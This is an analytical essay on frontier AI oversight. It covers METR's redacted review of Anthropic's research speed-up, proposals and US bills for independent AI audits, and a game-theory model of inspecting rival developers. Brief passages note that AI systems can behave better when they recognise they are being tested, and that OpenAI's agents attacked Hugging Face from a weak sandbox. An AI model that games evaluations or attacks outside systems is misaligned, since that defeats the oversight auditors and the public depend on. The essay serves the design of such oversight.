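METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version, and Brinsa describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

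METR is right about this. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 and the true figure is 95% likely to be between about 1.5 and 2.6, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is around 45%. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but "not yet by a factor of 2" still sounds much more certain than the private report.

The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from the public version alone.

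The August figure and METR's November estimate are not directly comparable, because Anthropic was estimating how much AI sped up its research, while METR's "about twice" includes hiring and every other cause. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 instead of 2, so AI would have sped up research by a factor of about 1.7. Both numbers are too uncertain for this to show that Anthropic's speedup from AI was below two in October.

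### What readers can conclude without the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, so readers can take those conclusions as METR's real opinion, but they can't check most of the reasons for them.

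Redaction weakens some of METR's findings more than others. The benchmark analysis gives an estimate of 1.9 times, and METR's overall judgement is about the same with a similarly wide range, so the redacted evidence does not seem to have changed the main estimate much. Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but not how much of the speed-up is due to AI rather than hiring or better ideas. The 80% share therefore probably depends much more on evidence the public hasn't seen, as does any view of what will happen next.

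The redacted material may not settle these questions either. METR writes that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that METR's own team was not unanimous. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers would lose little if the hidden evidence were a simple count that an honest assessor could report. But when experts can interpret the same evidence differently, readers need to see it to judge whether they agree with METR's interpretation.

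Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which adds a little support. But a company that sells AI may benefit from a reputation for fast progress, even if the same finding invites regulation. Agreement from an independent group that had read the same evidence would be much more convincing.

### Anthropic's reason and Parliament's request

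Anthropic told METR that the purpose of the redactions was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason but, unlike in 2025, did not endorse the redactions. It wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its reservations may be stronger than the ones it published.

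Cotra (2026), who works at METR, made the case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay published six weeks before the assessment. The essay argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to rely on their judgement. It says that publishing the evidence would also help companies learn from one another's safety work, bring in scientists with different incentives, and let everyone see which evaluators are competent.

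Anthropic's reason is strongest where it conflicts with the first of these benefits. Everyone is safer if a rival copies a better way to monitor agents, but the race gets faster if it copies a way to speed up research. Details of how Anthropic overcame a bottleneck could clearly accelerate the race. A rival would learn much less from a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress, though it might learn which kind of work is productive. Outsiders also can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's lead, because the same deletion can do both.

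On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company had until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, gave the same general reason for all the redactions and added that the material was highly commercially sensitive. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but conceded that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

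Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI developers. This is a fair reply, because White's letter had explained the danger of rivals learning the information but not why a confidential copy would reach them. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but that would be an argument about security arrangements, which the two sides could negotiate.

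### Showing the evidence to a few people

A government body with its own researchers may be a better recipient of the evidence than a parliamentary committee. Committee members could ask good questions about it, but most would need technical advisers to interpret it, and they couldn't discuss the details in a public hearing. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate because it already handles confidential information from developers and could tell the committee whether it agreed with METR.

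But the institute also depends on developers' cooperation. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would withhold new models. On 3 December, the government said in the parliamentary exchange *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026) that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before their release. The answer doesn't name the models, so it may be consistent with both reports. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would be in a stronger position, which is one argument for mandatory audits.

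A second assessor could show how much the conclusions depend on METR's judgement. It should review the same evidence and record its own estimates before learning how METR weighed it. If it also estimated about twice the earlier pace and an 80% share for AI, the public would have good reason to believe both figures. If it put AI's share at 40%, readers would know that the evidence was too ambiguous to support either number. METR's work took roughly 27 person-weeks, but a second team could start from material Anthropic has already gathered.

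Finding that team may be difficult because it needs people who understand how developers train frontier models but don't work for a rival. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face, but if Anthropic alone picks the second assessor, critics will suspect that it chose a friendly one. METR and the committee could instead propose several candidates and let Anthropic reject those with a conflict of interest.

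A secure reading room would limit what such readers could take away. They would read the evidence on machines that can't copy or send files, and Anthropic would check their notes for secrets before they left. This works well for large tables of data, which nobody can memorise, but readers could easily remember a research idea that fits into one sentence. They would therefore also need to sign confidentiality agreements and perhaps promise not to join a competitor for a year.

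Outside organisations can learn to handle secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most sensitive level, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, and they discuss it only by codename. But METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A reading room at Anthropic would let assessors read sensitive material without creating another copy that attackers could steal.

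Some steps would not require anyone else to read the unredacted report. METR could publish whether each redacted item raised or lowered the estimate, which would reveal little to a competitor. Anthropic could also set a date for releasing the evidence, since research secrets lose value as rivals catch up. In the meantime, it could give the committee a hash of the unredacted report, so that the committee could later check that the report had not been changed.

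## Proposals for a system of independent audits

METR could examine Anthropic's data only by invitation and on terms Anthropic had accepted. Several proposals from 2026 would instead require frontier developers to open their records to independent auditors, as publicly traded companies already do with their accounts.

### What an audit adds

An evaluation tests a model. An assessment is any outside examination of a model or company, and may combine evaluations with checks of particular claims. An audit is a more formal kind of assessment. The auditor applies criteria known in advance, has a legal or contractual right to the evidence, and takes responsibility for an opinion that customers, insurers and regulators can rely on.

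If auditors had a right to evidence, they could hold a refusal to provide it against the company. When Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power, METR had to continue without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that this count against the company in the published opinion.

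The paper is a detailed plan for a profession that barely exists yet. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems. They know the work well, but their employers would gain influence or income if audits became compulsory, which is a reason for a little caution about the paper's claims on how much auditing is needed.

### Auditing the whole company

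Brundage and colleagues organise their plan around eight principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Coverage of misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI |
| Whole organisation | Attention to models, computing hardware and governance, including models that only staff use |
| Levels of assurance | A stated grade of confidence for each conclusion |
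| Access | Non-public information in proportion to the risk, under secure conditions |
| Continuous monitoring | Conclusions that lapse when the audited system changes |
| Independence and expertise | No financial stake in the company, and specialists for each field |
| Rigour | Standard procedures, with tests that the auditor chooses and another auditor could repeat |
| Clarity | A report that gives its scope, exclusions, level, conclusions and reasoning |

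To test the scope, the team reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four risk categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This result gives only limited support for the scope, because the database mostly contains events that journalists heard about. The plan deliberately leaves out diffuse effects, such as people losing skills that they delegate to AI.

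The second principle matters most for the incidents of 2026. An accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the company. For example, the auditor may examine the flagship chatbot but not a research model with wider permissions, or the company may change a safety filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but its training servers badly. An audit limited to ChatGPT would not have found the weak sandbox from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

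Auditors would check each part of the company as often as it changes. They might review governance once or twice a year, look at new models and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor deployed systems for changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a set of safeguards. If one of these conditions changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody reviewed the change.

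### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Main methods | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attacks, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
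| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, full safety documents, samples of logs and computing records, staff across departments | Repeating the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | The company's results are reproducible, and it followed its own rules for this release |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, weights, training data and safety-related decisions | Continuous monitoring, accounting for all computing power, review of major decisions as they happen | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
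| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus facilities and hardware at short notice | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that set out to deceive its auditors might well succeed. The upper two levels are meant to catch deception. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, because the US and China might one day need this much confidence to rely on each other's promises about AI.

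Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed had some features of AAL-2 but covered only that topic.

The team thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic, because attested hardware and cryptographic proofs still can't cover most of what a frontier developer does.

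### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected against theft. An auditor would first ask which kinds of thief the claim covers, because a system that stops a dishonest employee may not stop an intelligence service. The developer then narrows the claim to say that only 40 named employees can reach the weights of its frontier models and that a professional criminal group could not copy them.

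| Level | What the auditor could say | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company has written access rules for this model, and we found no obvious gaps in them | Staff may ignore the rules, or another model's weights may be on a less secure server |
| AAL-2 | The rules worked in the systems we sampled, and the company fixed two weaknesses that our testers found | There may be a copy outside the sample, for example in a customer's data centre, or somebody may have hidden a breach |
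| AAL-3 | We traced every copy, and a year of monitoring showed no unexplained transfers | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring system or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | No copy left the company's control, even if senior staff had tried to conceal one | A thief may have used a technique that no expert had anticipated |

A single successful attack by the auditor's testers would disprove the claim at any level, but a failed attack proves much less. If there is a 50% chance that the system has an exploitable weakness, and skilled testers find such weaknesses 70% of the time, a failed attack lowers the chance to about 23%. A second team's failure, if it works independently, would lower it to about 8%, which is a good reason to use several teams for the most important claims. These figures apply only to thieves with about the same skill and resources as the testers, so they provide little assurance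 against theft by a state.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen therefore risked losing both sources of income if its audits displeased Enron.

Proposals for AI audits usually forbid payment that depends on the result. This rule is necessary, but an auditor who hopes to keep the contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for one with low standards.

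In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment, economists instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Auditing an AI company is far harder than measuring pollution, but auditors chosen and paid by the company would have similar incentives.

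Brundage and colleagues list several others who could pay for audits, without choosing one. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but they care mainly about losses they have insured, and some don't cover harm from AI. Business customers could pay, but they would have little reason to fund audits of models that a developer uses only internally. A levy on all frontier developers, with a regulator assigning the auditors, seems the best option because companies would then control neither the choice of auditor nor the fee. It would also make auditors more dependent on the regulator, so companies should be able to appeal against a biased appointment.

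Even a well-designed levy would not remove every conflict of interest. In other industries, rules treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are hardly that many companies at the AI frontier. AI auditors would therefore need work from other clients or a higher limit.

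Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction.

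The Carnegie study of California's law shows how small the AI governance field is. Since working on it, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a public register of such moves would help readers judge an auditor's independence.

### Accreditation and internal audit

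An audit system also needs a way to decide who is competent to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do technical work under an accredited lead.

A separate organisation would inspect the auditors. It would be based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal. The AI version could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access to see whether it reaches the same conclusion, and could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors. Its board would need strong representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries to limit industry capture.

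Many large companies also have an internal audit department, which checks other departments and usually reports to the board. Brundage and colleagues consider such departments too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. Internal auditors can still do work that outsiders would find expensive, because they work at the company all year and know where the records are. OpenAI's internal auditors could check every month, for example, whether staff pause a test when they can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

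An outside auditor could repeat a random sample of the internal team's checks instead of doing them all. If the results matched, the auditor could reasonably rely on the team for routine matters, but not for questions about the executives who set its budget.

### What Boeing and Enron can teach

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its work to Boeing, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

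These employees were much closer to an AI company's internal safety team than to an outside auditor. The case is therefore strong evidence against letting developers approve their own models, but little evidence of how well outside auditors would do. It also suggests that regulators need their own experts, because a regulator that cannot understand the evidence has to defer to the company.

The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. Aircraft designs stay much the same for years, while AI companies change their systems all the time. Investigators have learned from a century of air crashes, but the science of testing AI systems is young. AI systems can also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

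Financial auditing is a closer match because outsiders examine secret records and publish an opinion, but it has been poor at detecting deliberate fraud. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in bank accounts turned out not to exist, although an auditor had approved its financial statements for years.

A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but most evidence about an AI model has no second source. The closest equivalent may be a cloud company that rents computers to the developer, since its bills could reveal a large training run missing from the developer's records. There is also no agreed way to determine whether a model is safe enough, whereas accountants have detailed rules for calculating profit.

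### What existing laws require

Some laws already require independent audits of technology. New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the EU requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. These laws were not written to address catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and an evaluation of a model is narrower than an audit of a company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an independent audit.

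### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in the US Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
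| Question for the auditor | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | The same, and is the framework good enough? |
| Auditor | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the company | Also a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | Also a licensed verifier's report at least every six months |

Both categories cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The distinction between the two questions matters because if auditors checked only whether a company kept its promises, the company could pass more easily by promising less. The bill would partly prevent this, even for the smaller group, by having Commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

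An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was stricter about who could audit. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have required all large developers to have a licensed verifier, and that it caused immediate controversy.

The standard for very large developers is hard to apply because a verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An expert in cybersecurity can judge how easily someone could steal a model, but has no special ability to weigh that danger against faster medical research. A government could set the acceptable level of risk through a public process and leave verifiers to check whether the developer meets it.

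The bill deals better with access and redaction. Verifiers would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and their reports would cover models that the developer uses only internally. Commerce would receive the full report at the same time as the developer. The developer could redact the public version but would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. If federal or participating state officials thought the developer had removed too much, they could ask Commerce to review the decision within 30 days. A dispute like the one over METR's report could therefore go to an outside reviewer, though the public might still not see the evidence.

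The bill would give verifiers strong legal protection. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over deaths or serious injuries, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because a small auditor could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients. Brundage and colleagues would make protection conditional on following good practice and avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue. The bill relies more on the threat of losing a licence. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That could encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones harder to find.

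Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. Both criticisms are fair, because the bill doesn't specify which logs must exist before an audit begins, only that companies keep audit reports and supporting materials, and developers would hire their own verifiers. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the developer pay for the audit, so audits under the bill could not reach that level if developers paid for them.

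OpenAI has endorsed a bill that would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but the bill may still not pass. Six representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

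### Anthropic's rival draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which also relies on independent evaluators but gives the government less power over them and over developers.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
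|---|---|---|
| Government control of auditors | A licence for those that assess the largest developers | Registration with Commerce |
| Payment | The developer hires the auditor; pay for the yearly audit cannot depend on the result | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of the verifier's finding | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
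| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce can issue an emergency order | The government must first convince a court |
| Status | No House vote by mid-September | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

The difference between the two 72-hour limits could be important. If an evaluator discovered an imminent danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment, the wording reported in Bot Mutiny would not require a warning for another two months. A responsible evaluator would probably give one sooner, but a law should not depend on the evaluator being responsible.

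Registration would be quicker to set up than licensing and would give officials less power to exclude auditors they dislike, but customers would learn little from it about an auditor's competence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the draft bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic told Bot Mutiny's sources that the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June.

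Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the earlier draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Replacing those laws with working audits might be a good trade, but doing so before any auditor has a licence would temporarily leave oversight weaker than it is today.

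### An industry body and advice for California

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry standards body, following an essay Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published in July 2026. Developers know the technology best and could probably agree on technical standards faster than Congress, but they would be tempted to choose standards they already meet.

Some other industries combine private expertise with public authority. In the US electricity industry, a non-profit called NERC develops reliability standards, a federal regulator approves them, and companies that violate them can be fined. An AI body with similar powers and a mostly independent board could set the criteria for audits. Without those powers and that independence, it would be better suited to sharing test methods than to judging its own members.

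California can act without waiting for Congress or the companies. The Carnegie study advises the state on implementing its existing law and identifies early choices that will shape the results, including which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. Detailed frameworks help auditors, who can check a promise that two named executives will approve every release much more easily than a promise to take appropriate precautions. If California required specific commitments now, auditors could check them later, whichever law gave them access.

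### Would audits do more harm than good?

A clean audit could make people too confident. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious hidden flaw, and auditors find 60% of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. A clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 9%. But if customers then used the developer's model in three times as many risky settings, the expected harm would be higher than before the audit. Financial auditors have long struggled with a similar problem, because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud when it offers only reasonable assurance.

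Stating the assurance level and the exclusions on an audit report's first page would help careful readers, but others will see only that the company passed. Auditors should therefore give a separate conclusion, with an expiry date, for each claim instead of a single pass mark. Regulators should also be slow to relax other safeguards because of a clean report.

The shortage of auditors is more immediate. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. If a thorough audit took ten people six months, auditing five companies twice a year would occupy 50 of them permanently. That seems possible, but it would take experts away from research and from government institutes. Accounting firms could manage the process, and security testers and university researchers could supply some of the missing skills.

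The FRONTIER Act would delay the audit requirement for very large developers until a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with capacity for a client. This avoids requiring audits before anyone is licensed to do them, but a single small verifier would be enough to start the one-year period for every company. It would be safer to wait until there are enough licensed verifiers for all the companies covered, and to fix a latest start date so that slow licensing could not postpone the audits indefinitely.

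Developers also worry about leaks, especially if one auditor works for several rivals. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, and often let a separate "clean team" see the sensitive files while keeping its members away from commercial decisions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking and copying during the yearly audit and require auditors to work on the premises. These measures would reduce the risk without an unreasonable burden.

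The cost of the audits themselves looks modest for the companies covered. A very large developer under the bill spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a $5 million audit would add at most 0.15%. A $600,000 audit would add about 0.2% to the spending of a developer just above the lower thresholds, but would equal 3.6% of its revenue. Smaller companies would be exempt. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill would let startups build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

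The exemption makes sense only if dangerous models remain expensive to build, and they may not. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation. The bill does not let the department lower them. If better algorithms let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law.

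Other parts of the bill are more flexible. Commerce would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete because of new technology. Verifiers would also have to explain in their licence applications how they would keep their methods up to date. But they could lose a licence for departing from the approved plan in a way that impaired their work, so a cautious verifier might keep using an outdated test until Commerce approved a better one. A quick procedure for approving new tests would reduce this problem, as would letting verifiers add tests without permission if they also ran the approved ones.

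## How disputed evidence affects cooperation and regulation

Regulators can use an audit to check whether a developer kept its promises. Rival developers want the same information because a company that slows down for safety may lose its place at the frontier if the others don't slow down too. That company has to judge what its rivals are doing from evidence those rivals control.

### A game between two developers

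A simple game with invented payoffs shows how the quality of evidence affects this choice. Two developers each decide whether to race or to hold back, for example by not training a more capable model until they can monitor it properly. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

If two rivals can't check on each other, both will race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Each then gets 1, although both would get 3 if neither raced.

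Suppose they agree to hold back and appoint an inspector. If one of them cheats, the inspector detects it with probability d. If both are honest, the inspector still reports a violation by mistake with probability f. Any reported violation ends the agreement, and both go back to racing. The average payoffs are then:

honest restraint: 3(1 − f) + 1 × f = 3 − 2f

cheating: 4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

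Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when 3 − 2f ≥ 4 − 3d, which gives:

d ≥ (1 + 2f) / 3

With no false alarms, the inspector needs to catch only 33% of cheats. If the false-alarm rate f is 20%, the inspector needs to catch 47%, because an honest developer now has a one-in-five chance of losing the benefits of the agreement anyway.

Meeting this condition makes restraint stable but doesn't bring it about, since a developer that expects its rival to race should still race. An honest developer facing a cheat gets 1 if the inspector detects the cheating and 0 otherwise, for an average of d, while racing would bring 1. If p is the probability that the rival keeps the agreement, holding back is the better choice when:

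p ≥ (1 − d) / (2(d − f))

| False alarms (f) | Detection needed (d) | Confidence in the rival needed (p) if d = 0.6 | The same if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 100% | 10% |

Two companies that deeply distrust each other could still cooperate if they had a very good inspector. If the inspector is mediocre, each company must already be fairly confident that the other is honest, and false alarms make a large difference.

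An accused developer will often dispute the finding. Suppose an inspector has a 60% chance of catching a violator (d = 0.6) and a 20% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant developer (f = 0.2), which is enough for restraint to hold. If disputes overturn half of all findings, whether or not they are true, d falls to 0.3 and f to 0.1. The agreement now needs a d of at least 0.40, so it fails. If a review instead cleared 90% of the wrongly accused and only 10% of the violators, d would be 0.54 and f would be 0.02, and restraint would hold comfortably. Developers therefore need a way to settle disputes as well as detect violations.

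The game assumes that the inspector finds a violation before the developer that cheated has gained a lasting lead, and that developers respond to every finding by racing. In practice, they could ask questions or request another inspection. The game also leaves out repeated play, which would usually make restraint easier because a developer that cheated would lose future benefits too. It doesn't include a third developer outside the agreement, which would make restraint harder. The payoffs also leave out the effects of the race on everyone else.

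The payoff from racing against a restrained rival matters most. If it were 6 instead of 4, the inspector would need to catch 60% of cheats even with no false alarms. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research might value a lead that highly.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the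 rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since the proposal at least names a measure, but it defines neither d nor the consequences of detection because it specifies no checker or penalty.

The suggested measure is perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities p_1 to p_n to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

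log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_n) / n

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 give a log-perplexity of 0.66. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of about 0.90. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop from 0.90 to 0.69 means the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises from 41% to 50%.

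OpenAI published perplexity scores for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

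### Kaplan's reply and the problem of gaming

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment because it could accelerate rivals. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", which suggests that one company's disclosure can make it easier for another to disclose.

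Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining only partly determines how capable a model is. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. This can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table gives the figures Faisal reports. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
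|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Such a limit would also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this kind of training brings its own alignment problems, so the limit could push companies towards a riskier way of improving their models.

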